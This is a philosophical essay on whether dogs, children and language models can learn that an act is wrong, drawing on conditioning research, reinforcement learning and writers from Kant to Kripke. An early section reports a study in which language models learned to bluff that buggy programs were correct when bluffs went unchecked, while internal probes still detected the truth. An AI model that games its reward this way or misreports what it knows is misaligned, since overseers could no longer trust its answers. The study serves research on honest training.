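# Whether Machines and Animals Can Learn That an Act Is Morally Wrong

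## The difference between avoiding an act and knowing that it is wrong

Moral learning is the process by which a person, and perhaps an animal or a machine, comes to treat some acts as wrong. Psychologists study it in children and animals, philosophers ask what it consists of, and computer scientists try to build something like it into software. Parents, dog trainers and AI developers all use reward and punishment, often successfully, but from the outside a learner that has merely stopped doing something looks much like one that thinks the act is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed to know that an act is wrong. Some hold that only a being able to weigh reasons can know this. Others think that people themselves learn the idea through praise and blame, or that an animal moved by another's pain already acts for a moral reason. Judging between these views requires knowing how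 the training works and the different things "learning not to" can mean.

### A dog, a child and a language model

Solomon (1964), a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes in *Punishment* how his laboratory raised puppies, swatting them with a newspaper when they ate horsemeat and rewarding them when they ate pellets. Afterwards the puppies ate pellets eagerly, but they would starve to death when horsemeat was the only food available. Solomon called these observations preliminary and gave no figures. He offered them as an example of how powerful even a mild punishment becomes when the animal has another, rewarded way of getting what it wants.

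In *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) followed 26 American families, mostly well educated, with home visits of two and a half hours when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. Mothers held the child back and gave direct commands more often when the child hurt someone than when the child climbed on the furniture or spilled something. They were also less likely to distract or soothe the child, or to give in. Children obeyed most readily and protested least when the prohibition was about hurting someone. Dahl points out that parents might need to be firm about hitting because, unlike falling off a couch, it doesn't hurt the child who does it, so she depends on other people's reactions to learn that anything is wrong.

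A language model is a program that generates text, and its developers can penalize it for lying. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a task in which the model must say whether a short computer program is correct. If the model reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If the model says the program is correct, the scheme rewards the answer without checking it, so the model can always earn a reward by bluffing that a buggy program is correct.

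The training method samples eight answers to the same question, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so a low reward works as a penalty. Let *b* be the reward for a bluff, *r* the reward for a valid bug report, and *p* the share of the model's bug reports that are valid before this training begins. To a first approximation, the model keeps reporting honestly when *p* × *r* is larger than *b*. One of the models had a *p* of 0.735, so the reward for a valid bug report had to be about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. In the experiments, no run above this threshold ended in general bluffing. Most runs well below it did, though a model whose bug reports improved fast enough could avoid this. When the reward for bug reports was too high, with *p* × *r* at three times *b*, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.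 The models' reports thus depended on the rewards, but in a companion task about logical proofs, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still pick out the true answer after the model had stopped giving it.

### Conditioning and reinforcement learning

Conditioning is learning that links an act or a signal with a pleasant or unpleasant outcome. *Differences Between Pet Training and Animal Conditioning*, by the philosopher Garthoff, describes its two forms. In classical conditioning, the animal learns to associate one stimulus with another. Ivan Pavlov rang a bell whenever he gave his dogs food, and eventually the dogs salivated at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, which Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner made famous, the animal repeats an act more often if the consequences are pleasant and less often if they are unpleasant.

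Both forms are probably at work in the puppies. On one account Solomon discusses, an animal first comes to fear the sensations that accompany the forbidden act, which for the puppies are the smell and taste of horsemeat. Anything it then does that removes the fear, such as backing away from the dish, is reinforced. Solomon calls the result passive avoidance learning. His usual example is a hungry rat that has learned to run down an alley for food and then gets an electric shock there instead. The rat soon stays in the start box. Solomon notes that the experimenter specifies which act brings the shock but not what the rat must do instead.

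Reinforcement learning is the computer scientist's version. A program, usually called an agent, acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and adjusts its behaviour so as to obtain more of that number; negative numbers serve as penalties. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the agent's rule for choosing acts its policy and describes learning as the adjustment of that policy in the light of experience. In the simplest case the agent keeps a running estimate of how well each act turns out, its value, and corrects the estimate after every try:

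new value = old value + step size × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the error, which is the difference between what happened and the agent's estimate. The step size sets how much of the error the agent corrects after each try. For example, an agent with a step size of 0.3 might try an act six times, starting with a value of 0 for that act. The first three tries each bring a penalty of −1, and the last three bring neither penalty nor reward.

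| Try | Outcome | Old value | Error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.66 | +0.66 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.46 | +0.46 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.32 | +0.32 | −0.23 |

(Values in the table are rounded to two places, but each step is calculated from the exact values.) Each penalty changes the value less than the one before, because the agent's estimate already accounts for most of the penalty. Once the penalties stop, each harmless try moves the value 30% of the remaining distance back to zero.

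A language model can give too many different answers for anyone to store a value for each, so training instead changes its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how likely each piece of text is. Lambert (2025) describes the usual order in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then train it on examples of instructions and good replies. Next they collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally they use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards answers that score well and away from those that score badly. They do this by sampling answers to a prompt, scoring each one, and adjusting the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues,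 *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026). Some developers now write down their aims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models describes a first phase of training on internet text and other data, and a later phase meant to align the models' behaviour with the values in a written constitution. The company also pays workers to choose between answers.

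### What the number leaves out

A value of −0.51 shows only roughly how bad an act has turned out to be, since two penalties of −1 produce it and so does a single penalty of −1.7. The calculation doesn't include the reason for the penalty, so it would be the same whether the act was eating the wrong food, touching a hot stove or biting a child. Similar information is lost when language models are trained with reward models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that reward models typically give one number for a whole answer. A false answer and a merely rude one can therefore receive the same low score.

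The learner may have more to draw on than the size of the penalty. A puppy has a brain, a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, and Bottman and Oblomkov used a classifier to find information about the truth inside a model that had been rewarded for bluffing. But whatever a learner understands about why an act is wrong must come from something other than the size of the penalty.

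The update rule also affects how we should interpret behaviour, because a single penalty can make an agent avoid an act permanently. Suppose that doing something else has a value of 0 and that the agent always picks the act with the higher value. After one penalty, the value of the penalised act falls to −0.30, so the agent never picks it again and the value stays there. The recovery in the last three rows of the table requires an agent that keeps trying the act. Programmers prevent this problem by making the agent occasionally choose an option that looks worse. In a standard textbook simulation of 2,000 problems with ten options each, an agent that always took the option with the best record found the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early tries of the best option had given poor results, and it did not return to that option.

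A puppy that will not touch horsemeat is stuck in the same way, since it cannot find out that the newspaper is gone. Clay and colleagues found something related in language models that were rewarded only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after a long period without improvement. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it hardly ever produced the quotation and so was hardly ever rewarded. When near misses earned partial credit, models could learn even behaviour that had been almost absent. Training of this kind acts only on what the learner does. An avoidance that lasts for years, even when it badly harms the learner, is therefore weak evidence that the learner thinks the act is wrong, since an estimate that is never updated would produce the same avoidance.

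### Five things a learner might have achieved

A year or two later, one of Dahl's toddlers might be furious with her brother and not hit him. She may simply be *avoiding an act*, because hitting used to bring a grip on the wrist and a sharp "no", and starting the movement now feels unpleasant. This kind of avoidance need not match any rule. She might stay away from her brother altogether, or hold back only in the kitchen, where most of the scoldings happened.

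If she holds back wherever the rule against hitting applies, she is *conforming to a rule*, meaning that she behaves as the rule requires, whatever the cause. Dogs can conform to a rule in some situations and not in others. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) reviews earlier research in which dogs took forbidden food less often when a person was watching than when the person had turned away or left the room. This suggests that the dogs had learned when the food was safe to take. The effect may be fragile, however. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, which covers dogs in five populations, reports no significant difference in how often they took the food when their owners' eyes were open versus closed.

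*Following a rule* requires more. The girl must hold back because of the rule, and she would catch herself if she noticed her hand going up. Some philosophers deny that conditioning alone can teach a learner to follow a rule in this sense. A person can also follow a rule without thinking that breaking it would be wrong, as people do in card games. When someone is *refraining because the act is wrong*, the wrongness itself is their reason for holding back.

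The classic illustration is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In Velleman's version, two men both give correct change, one because he wants to attract customers and the other, who would rather cheat, solely because cheating is forbidden. In Kant's terms, the first acts in accordance with duty and the second acts from duty, and only the second man's act has moral worth. Many readers find it odd that Kant ranks the would-be cheat's honesty so high, but one can reject his view of worth and keep the distinction. An observer could not tell the men apart by their takings at the end of the day. The obvious test is to ask what each would do if cheating became safe and profitable.

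Removing the incentive to avoid an act exposes a learner that is still weighing consequences, but it does not distinguish a principle from a habit that has persisted after its cause is gone. Solomon's puppies would pass this test, because they refused the horsemeat when nobody was punishing them, even when refusing it was killing them. Telling principle from habit requires knowing how the learner judges cases that its training never covered, and whether it can give any reason for its judgments.

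*Moral understanding* is a grasp of why an act is wrong that is good enough to judge new cases and to give reasons to others. Someone can refrain from an act because it is wrong without having much moral understanding. A small child may take her mother's word that hitting is wrong, and sincerely act on it, with no idea why it is wrong. If she understands that hitting is wrong because it hurts, she can work out that pinching is wrong too and that a pat on the back is not. According to the research that Dahl reviews, children of three to four already see the rule against harm as different in kind from rules about mess or manners. They think it has its own justification, applies everywhere, and could not be cancelled by people agreeing to drop it.

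### "Moral" in two senses, and three kinds of standing

Writers on animal morality generally agree that a creature is moral only if the right sort of psychology underlies its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "moral". In the descriptive sense, morality is the code or values that a person or group holds, whether or not they are good. In the normative sense, it is the correct or best-justified code. *The Definition of Morality*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives this double use as one reason to doubt that a single definition will suit every discussion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists mostly work with the descriptive sense, studying what people judge to be good or bad and how those judgements affect their behaviour.

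Popular talk about moral animals confuses whether an animal behaves well with whether it has a moral outlook. When a gorilla called Binti Jua cradled an unconscious three-year-old who had fallen into her enclosure at a zoo in Illinois, people called her a hero and the American Legion gave her a medal. This praise assumes a normative standard. Whether gorillas have anything like a moral outlook is a descriptive question, and even a gorilla that behaves abominably could have one.

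The phrase "learns that the act is wrong" uses both senses at once. Someone brought up to believe that writing with the left hand is wicked has acquired a moral belief in the descriptive sense, and may act on it with a clear conscience and great effort. But nobody can learn that it is wicked, because it isn't. Nor is there anything wrong with a puppy eating horsemeat, so however rich a puppy's mind might be, it could not have learned from the newspaper that doing so was wrong. Hitting and lying are better examples, because a learner who came to believe they were wrong could be right.

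Knowing that an act is wrong is also different from being responsible for it. Philosophers usually define a moral agent as a being that can be held responsible for what it does and can fairly be praised or blamed. A four-year-old may be able to explain why hitting is wrong, but nobody would put her on trial for hitting someone. Conversely, people generally hold psychopaths responsible to some extent despite their impairments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers also recognize beings in between, such as Mark Rowlands's "moral subjects", which sometimes act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do.

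Garthoff explains the difference in pets by contrasting punishment with operant conditioning. Punishing a person is meant to make them understand that they have transgressed and deserve the punishment, whereas operant conditioning has no such aim. He thinks a dog can transgress, because it can come to understand how to act better, but cannot do moral wrong, because it cannot examine its own mind or ask whether an act was justified. This conclusion assumes that animals do not reflect in this way, though he says only that the evidence for such reflection is not strong.

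Whether a being deserves moral consideration is also a separate question, about what others owe it. Others owe a newborn baby a great deal, even though it doesn't know that any act is wrong and isn't responsible for what it does. A dog that has no idea why biting is wrong can still suffer when someone starves it, and most people would count that suffering as a reason not to starve it.

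## The view that learning wrongness requires weighing reasons

Many philosophers think that a being can learn that an act is wrong only if it can step back from its own motives and ask whether to act on them. They call this requirement a reflection condition. Kant's reluctantly honest shopkeeper meets it when he notices that he wants to cheat and asks himself whether to go ahead, though his customers can't see him do this. If these philosophers are right, Solomon's puppies could not have learned a moral lesson from being swatted with a newspaper, even if he had swatted them for biting a child.

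### From an impulse to a question

In *Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2004) builds the case from Kant's account of action. Whenever an animal acts, something has struck it as attractive or repellent in a particular way, for example as food, a rival or a danger. She calls this the incentive. The animal also has a principle, which is its way of responding to things of that kind. A cat has the principle of chasing small scurrying creatures, so a mouse's movements give it an incentive to chase. The smell of a baking pie can make a person salivate or walk to the kitchen, but only the walk is an action, because the person takes an interest in pie to be a reason for going. Korsgaard thinks that animals also act, rather than respond as mere mechanisms, because they have an automatic sense that some response is appropriate, although she admits that it is difficult to say exactly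 what this amounts to.

For Korsgaard, an animal's principles are its instincts, and she uses "instinct" broadly enough to include what the animal has learned. A puppy that has run into a porcupine and a beehive will afterwards see both as things to avoid. She calls this ability to acquire new responses intelligence, and distinguishes it from rationality, which even a very intelligent animal could lack entirely.

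A frightened animal is aware of the thing that frightens it. A person can also be aware that she is frightened and that her fear is pushing her to run away. Korsgaard considers this difference decisive, because someone who notices an inclination can ask, "But should I?" Thomas Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, points out that on her account the person must also be free to step back from the inclination and question it. Korsgaard adds that people can't entirely avoid this questioning, because once they notice the principle they are about to act on, they have to endorse it or reject it.

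Kant proposed a test for answering the question "But should I?" Suppose a shopkeeper plans to give short change in order to make money. His maxim is the whole plan, both the act and its end, and he should ask whether he could will it as a law for everyone. If he finds that he could not will every seller to do the same, then in Korsgaard's terms he has laid down a law against it, and he obeys a law of his own making when he gives the right change. Since the plan fails the test for any rational being, he can also demand that others refrain. "That would be wrong" is thus one possible answer to the question of whether to do something, and a creature that never faces that question can't conclude that an act would be wrong.

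Korsgaard also distinguishes two ways of holding back. A dog that wants a piece of meat may leave it alone because its fear of its owner is stronger than its hunger. A person can leave the meat because she judges that taking it would be wrong, and she can give up the goal along with the act. In Korsgaard's terms, the puppies that starved rather than eat horsemeat held back in the first way, because their fear was stronger than their hunger. A program that always picks the act with the highest value also holds back in this way.

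Korsgaard (2010) thinks the judgment "this is wrong" moves people differently from an impulse, though a sceptic might answer that it is just one more impulse, which wins when it is the strongest. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, she calls the capacity to be motivated to do something by the thought that one ought to do it "normative self-government". She describes this as a matter of the form of a motive, not its content. A chimpanzee and a person may both comfort the loser of a fight out of concern, but only the person can do it because she thinks she should. Korsgaard therefore thinks that biologists who trace morality back to kindness among apes have left out an essential part of it. Her claim is hard to test, since the two acts of comfort could look exactly alike.

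People can accept a reflection condition without accepting Kant's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar conditions in traditions that disagree with him about much else. Aristotle thought that a virtuous agent must know that the act is virtuous and choose it for that reason. David Hume and Adam Smith based morality on feeling, but they thought sympathy becomes a moral judgment only when people correct it by taking a wider view, which Smith described as that of an impartial observer. Sympathy needs correcting because a bystander can easily feel sorry for a bully who is being scolded. According to Beth Dixon, a being that can't ask whether its compassion is properly directed has compassion only in a thin, nonmoral sense. Even Frans de Waal, the ethologist who argued that primates feel empathy, was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because he saw little evidence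 that other animals judge acts that don't affect them. Korsgaard also makes a smaller claim, which she thinks everyone should accept, that at least some moral qualities depend on reflection, since people may praise a dog for its affection but nobody blames it for being unprincipled.

### The fence and the reason for the fence

The American philosopher Jean Hampton applied a similar idea to punishment in *The Moral Education Theory of Punishment* (1984). She compared the criminal law to an electric fence around a pasture. An animal that touches the fence a few times learns to stay away, and so does a person, but the person can also ask why someone put the fence there. Hampton writes, in a passage quoted in the Pomona College course notes *Hampton's Educational Theory* (2024), that punishment should lead the wrongdoer "to reflect on the moral reasons" for the barrier. He should then reject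 the act for those reasons, not merely to avoid pain.

Most legal systems also punish to deter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that deterrence gives an offender prudential reasons, since she will not want to be punished again, while reform is meant to change her moral motives. Hampton agreed that society needs deterrence but did not think that this need could justify punishing anyone. A system that relied on deterrence alone would control people as farmers control livestock with a fence, as if they could not understand why the fence was there.

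The role of pain in this theory is uncertain. The animal and the person get the same shock, and whatever more the person learns comes from thinking about the fence or hearing an explanation of it. According to the Pomona College notes, a penalty does show that society is serious about the prohibition, but Hampton's case is incomplete because she doesn't show how punishment would educate. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had already raised this difficulty in *Hegel's theory of punishment*. He argued that solitude, religion or teaching may change a prisoner's character, but that the punishment as such has not then improved him. He also argued that unhappiness may convince someone that vice is against his interests but will not teach him to reject it on moral grounds. If McTaggart is right, a penalty can at most get the learner's attention. That would weaken the theory as an account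 of punishment, but it would support the claim that learning wrongness requires reasons.

Hampton later gave up the theory as a complete justification of punishment. *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment* (Dagger, 2011) quotes her 1992 admission that a moral message would be "completely lost" on too many criminals. Her examples were amoral risk-takers, revolutionary zealots and sociopathic personalities. If education were the only purpose of punishment, there would be no good reason to punish such people, however terrible their crimes. She also came to think the theory neglected victims. She argued instead that punishment denies the wrongdoer's implicit claim to be worth more than the victim. She still thought, however, that states had some obligation to educate offenders morally.

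These doubts are about what justifies punishment, so they don't undermine her point about the fence, but they do limit what reflection can achieve. A revolutionary zealot can ask why the law forbids killing officials, and has probably worked out an answer that favours killing them. An amoral risk-taker may understand the reason for a law and not care. Being able to ask why a barrier exists might be necessary for learning that crossing it is wrong, but it can't be sufficient.

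### Punishment as threat and as taming

Hegel had already made a complaint like Hampton's about deterrence in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), where he criticized the jurist Feuerbach for basing punishment on threat. In a note added to section 99, he compares this to a man raising a stick to a dog, and objects that it fails to treat a human being with the freedom and respect due to one. He argues that to threaten someone is to presuppose that he is not free and to try to force him with the idea of something bad. He adds that a free person may even defy a threat to show that it can't force him.

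Hegel was concerned with what justice requires and had no theory of what dogs learn. He is also hard to cite in support of Hampton, because he objects to reform as well as deterrence. He thinks both treat punishment superficially, as an evil that some later good must make up for, when the real issue is that someone has infringed a right and the infringement must be undone. But he shares a premise with the Kantians. In section 100 he says that a criminal's act, as the act of a rational being, lays down a law that the criminal has recognized, and that the penalty is therefore the criminal's own right. This reasoning does not apply to a dog that steals food, because the dog lays down no law.

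In the Second Essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argues that punishment has much the same effect on people as on animals. In both, it increases fear, sharpens cunning and brings desires under control. It "tames man, but does not make him 'better'". He claims that for thousands of years, offenders who were caught thought that something had unexpectedly gone wrong, not that they should have acted differently. They became more cautious and secretive, and took the penalty as they might an illness.

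Nietzsche gives no figures and relies on what he calls the unanimous opinion of conscientious observers of prisons. His claim is too strong if applied to every offender. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research in the 1970s persuaded many criminologists that punishment could not reform anyone, but later work has made them somewhat more hopeful. Nietzsche's explanation, which doesn't depend on figures, is that the offender sees police and courts spy, trick, bribe, imprison and kill with a good conscience. He finds it hard to believe that such acts are wrong in themselves, because his judges seem to condemn them only when certain people do them. The same problem arises when a parent slaps a child for slapping.

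Unlike the Kantians, who admired conscience, Nietzsche called the bad conscience an illness. He thought people contracted it when life in society, including its punishments, blocked their aggressive instincts, which then turned inwards. Korsgaard draws on this idea in her 2010 lecture, speculating that moral motivation may have begun when instincts for dominance turned inwards. She can accept such a violent origin without giving up her argument, because the argument concerns what people do when they question their motives, not how they became able to question them.

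### What instruction adds to conditioning

Korsgaard's division between intelligence and rationality has no obvious place for a well-trained dog, which seems to understand more than a puppy that has met a porcupine. Garthoff accounts for such a dog by distinguishing three kinds of learning. Spraying a cat with water when it nibbles a houseplant is conditioning. In instruction, the trainer addresses the animal and tries to improve its reasoning about what to do, as when a dog learns its way around an agility course or through a new pet door. Garthoff thinks instruction involves understanding, so it can work only with animals that think. He considers it extremely likely that dolphins, apes and elephants think, and he treats dogs as animals that people can instruct.

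Education goes further, aiming for a learner who can explain the world, weigh the reasons for a decision and ask whether an act was justified. Parents are educating a child when they ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Garthoff says this kind of learning requires critical thinking and a concept of self. Some animals recognize their own bodies in mirrors, and some birds keep track of how long ago they stored their food and how perishable it is, but he doesn't think such findings are strong evidence of either capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions research suggesting that monkeys and dolphins can monitor how uncertain they are. An animal can know it is unsure without asking whether its motive is good. Korsgaard says that only evidence can settle which species are rational, and allows that some animals may be.

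The three kinds of learning help explain Garthoff's view that a dog can transgress but not do moral wrong. An instructed dog can fail to behave as well as it knows how, and may then deserve a rebuke. Doing moral wrong would mean failing in an obligation, and Garthoff connects obligations with relationships in which people give each other reasons, make excuses and apologize. An owner who seriously expects a dog to justify itself is asking too much of it. On this view, a dog can understand what to do without understanding why anything is wrong.

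Others would hold animals more responsible for what they do. Martha Nussbaum thinks that a properly trained dog is to some extent accountable for biting a child, since it can reliably follow rules about good behaviour. Ferrin, in *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible*, argues that responsibility depends on the quality of an animal's will, and that some animals are responsible for what they do even if they can't reflect on it. But dropping the reflection condition has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. Shupe, in *Punishing Moral Animals* (2021), starts from the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and concludes that if some animals are moral agents, then some of them sometimes deserve punishment. He also explores whether humans are best placed to punish them. Anyone who finds this absurd can keep the reflection condition, or can equally give up the idea that wrongdoers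 deserve to suffer.

### Young children and people who act without thinking

The reflection condition may exclude many people as well as animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some critics think Korsgaard's version is too demanding for young children, people with significant cognitive disabilities and arguably many ordinary adults. The condition also fits badly with how people praise courage. Someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger doesn't first ask whether her impulse is a reason to act, and people often admire her for not stopping to think.

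Defenders can reply that the condition requires people to be able to weigh reasons, not to do so every time they act. Garthoff concedes that people mostly don't ask themselves ethical questions, but says that they can. The rescuer could have checked herself if her impulse had been to push the stranger under, and she can explain afterwards why it was right to jump in. A dog that drags every swimmer to the bank, drowning or not, may have just as kind an impulse but has no way to correct it. Mark Rowlands doubts that reflection gives anyone this control, since we can then ask what controls the reflection. Even if it does, an ability that the rescuer never used can't be what made her rescue good. The ability is better evidence of what she knows, because it affects what she would do if her impulses led her astray.

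Children are a harder case. Korsgaard says that infants are rational beings whose reason has not yet developed, and that this doesn't affect their standing, although she doesn't defend the claim in *Fellow Creatures*. Her answer explains why others have duties to a baby, but it doesn't imply that the baby knows right from wrong. Levy, in *What Makes Us Moral?*, accepts that very young children, like animals, are morally excused because they can't understand or obey moral commands. This seems correct for a one-year-old. Some researchers think infants have a rudimentary moral sense because they prefer those who help to those who hinder, but a baby could have this preference without any idea that hindering is wrong.

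This view is less convincing for the three- and four-year-olds in the research that Dahl reviews, who thought that the rule against harm would still hold if everyone agreed to drop it. They seem to have understood something about why harm is forbidden, but that doesn't show that they can examine their own motives. Hampton requires a learner to ask what a rule is for, while Korsgaard requires her to ask whether what she wants to do is justified. A girl who sees her brother crying and realizes that people forbid hitting because it hurts has done what Hampton asks, though she may never have examined her own impulses.

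Hampton's requirement is closer to moral understanding, which concerns the act rather than the learner's own motives. Those who think that learning wrongness requires weighing reasons could therefore drop the demand for self-examination and accept that young children can learn that an act is wrong. They would then need a new argument for excluding animals, because an animal's inability to examine its own mind would no longer rule it out.

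### Justifying morality and having a moral outlook

Simon Fitzpatrick and Nelson, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, suspect that philosophers who require reflection are answering the wrong question. Kantians want to explain why moral obligations have authority over everyone. In *The Sources of Normativity*, an earlier series of lectures, Korsgaard says that when morality requires people to sacrifice their lives, or what makes their lives sweet, they may well ask why they should. She thinks they are owed an account of what makes acts right that they can accept without losing their conviction. Her account relies on reflection because she thinks obligations get their authority from rational beings governing themselves.

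An explanation of what gives morality its authority need not describe the thinking of everyone who believes murder is bad. People believed murder was bad long before Kant proposed his test, just as they could count sheep before anyone had a theory of numbers. If people can hold ordinary moral convictions without the abilities that philosophers use to justify them, an animal might also have something like a moral outlook, even if it could never reflect on its attitudes or correct them.

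Korsgaard can reply that normative self-government is partly a psychological claim about what moves a person to act. Someone who merely recoils from killing has an aversion. To have a moral conviction, she must also be able to think that she ought not to kill, even when she badly wants to. So Fitzpatrick and Nelson have a good case against requiring every moral being to test its maxims, but a weaker one against requiring the thought "I ought not to". That thought may not take much reflection. A small child who has accepted her mother's word that hitting is wrong can have it without questioning her mother or herself.

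Their objection is also weaker against a claim about learning than against a claim about having a moral outlook, because a moral outlook can be full of mistakes, but nobody can learn that an act is wrong unless it is. In Aristotle's and Smith's theories, people correct their moral attitudes by reflecting on them. Someone who can't question her convictions will keep the false ones as firmly as the true ones, and if her training gave her true ones, she may just have been lucky in her trainers. This is a good reason to think reflection makes people better at learning what is wrong. It doesn't prove that nobody can learn it without reflection, since people know many things only because someone reliable told them, and a child whose mother has good judgment is relying on more than luck.

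## The view that conditioned behaviour does not follow rules

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein have another reason to doubt that a dog can learn that an act is wrong, one that doesn't depend on whether dogs can examine their own motives. Thinking that an act is wrong means thinking that anyone who did it would be making some kind of mistake, and a mistake requires a standard. On this view, conditioning can make an animal's behaviour match a standard, but only the trainer has that standard in mind.

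### Fitting a rule and following it

A toddler who happens to push a bishop diagonally across a chessboard conforms to a rule of chess, but a player who moves it diagonally because that is how bishops move is following the rule. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses at length what this difference consists of in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

Wittgenstein's best-known example suggests that we can't explain how the player follows a rule just by saying that she has it in her head. A teacher trains a pupil to write out a series by adding 2, and the pupil gets every exercise up to 1,000 right. When asked to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, and the pupil is puzzled, because he thought he was going on in the same way. He had understood "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". Repeating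 the instruction won't help, because he has already misunderstood those words.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes the paradox that Wittgenstein drew from such cases. If every course of action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, so nothing really accords or conflicts with the rule. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding a rule can't always be a matter of interpreting it. People show that they understand a rule by what they treat as following or breaking it, as part of a shared custom.

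### The dog with sugar on its nose

The British philosopher Peter Winch applied these ideas to animals in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). His example is a dog that has learned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its trainer says a certain word. The trainer decides what counts as doing the same trick again. If the sugar falls off and the dog leaves it on the floor, or if the dog eats the sugar when someone coughs, the trainer settles whether it has done the trick. In Winch's view, it makes sense to say the dog has mastered a trick only because of its relation to human beings. Gene Callahan quotes and criticizes the passage where Winch says this in *Winch on Following a Rule*.

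Winch contrasts the dog with a pupil who sees a teacher write 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to continue the series. If the pupil only copied the teacher, he would write 2, 4, 6, 8 again. To write 10, he must do something the teacher has not done and realize that some ways of continuing are allowed and others are not. Winch says the dog has been conditioned to respond, while the pupil knows how to go on. The pupil need not be able to state the rule. Winch requires only that it make sense to distinguish a right from a wrong way of doing what the pupil is doing, which is less than Korsgaard's requirement that people question their own impulses.

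Winch was arguing against Michael Oakeshott, a political philosopher who thought that much of moral life was a matter of habit. Oakeshott had also described moral conduct as conduct to which there is an alternative, and Winch used this description against him. A person need not think of the alternative, but she must be able to understand what acting differently would have been like. An honest man may never think of stealing money that he badly needs and could easily take. His restraint is honest because he knows what stealing would be. On Winch's account, the dog has no idea what it would be to do otherwise, because it has no idea what it is doing, so leaving a purse untouched makes it neither honest nor dishonest.

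### Twenty punished thefts

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made Wittgenstein's paradox sharper, and harder to confine to dogs, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus", which Kripke defines as follows:

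x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

Every sum she has done fits both operations. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, something about her must make it false. She can't point to an earlier instruction about 68 + 57, because she never gave herself one. She wants to say that she is applying the same rule as before, but then she has to say which rule that was. Kripke answers, in a passage Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

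A dog's training history can also fit more than one rule. Suppose a dog steals meat twenty times, always with its owner in the room, and the owner punishes it every time. The punishments fit both "do not take meat" and "do not take meat while watched" equally well, but only the first rule forbids taking meat when the owner is out.

Further punishments narrow down the possible rules only if they occur in new kinds of situation. Suppose that only three things vary: whether the owner is in the room, whether the dog is at home, and whether the meat is cooked. That makes eight kinds of situation. A rule could forbid or allow taking the meat in each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If the twenty thefts were all of one kind, punishing them leaves 128 rules, as many as a single punishment would leave. Each punishment in a new kind of situation halves the number, and after punishments in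 all eight kinds, only "do not take meat" is left.

But this result depends on having listed everything that could matter. If the radio could also matter, and it was on throughout the training, there are sixteen kinds of situation and the training has covered only eight. The other eight leave 256 possible rules again. An owner who watches through a hidden camera and punishes the dog afterwards can rule out "not while the owner is in the room", but not "not while the owner can find out". Varying the punishments more does narrow the candidates, and a trainer who varies only what matters in practice may get a very reliable dog. But more variation can't reduce the candidates to one, because the training always holds something constant.

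The difficulty so far is how the dog, or anyone else, can work out which rule a trainer has in mind. Real learners get round much of it by finding some rules more natural than others, and people can infer a rule from very few examples. Kripke's problem is deeper, because his sceptic grants the woman a perfect memory and full access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, and still asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

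Suppose a dog trained not to take meat eats some while its owner is out. It has either broken the rule "do not take meat" or kept the rule "do not take meat while watched". If its rule is whatever matches its dispositions, the dog can never break a rule, because every theft reveals another exception. Kripke raises this problem for people, who are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic as well as to get sums right. He adds that their dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. A disposition is also a fact about what someone will do, whereas a rule settles what she ought to do.

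Other proposals run into similar trouble. If the woman says that she learned a general instruction for adding, the sceptic asks what she meant by its words. If she points out that addition is the simpler hypothesis, Kripke replies that simplicity may help people choose between hypotheses but doesn't explain what would make one of them true. Appealing to a machine that computes addition doesn't solve the problem either, because real machines wear out and jam, and whether a strange output counts as a fault depends on what the machine is for. Similarly, when a language model bluffs, its developers may call this a malfunction, but it is one only by the standard of what they wanted.

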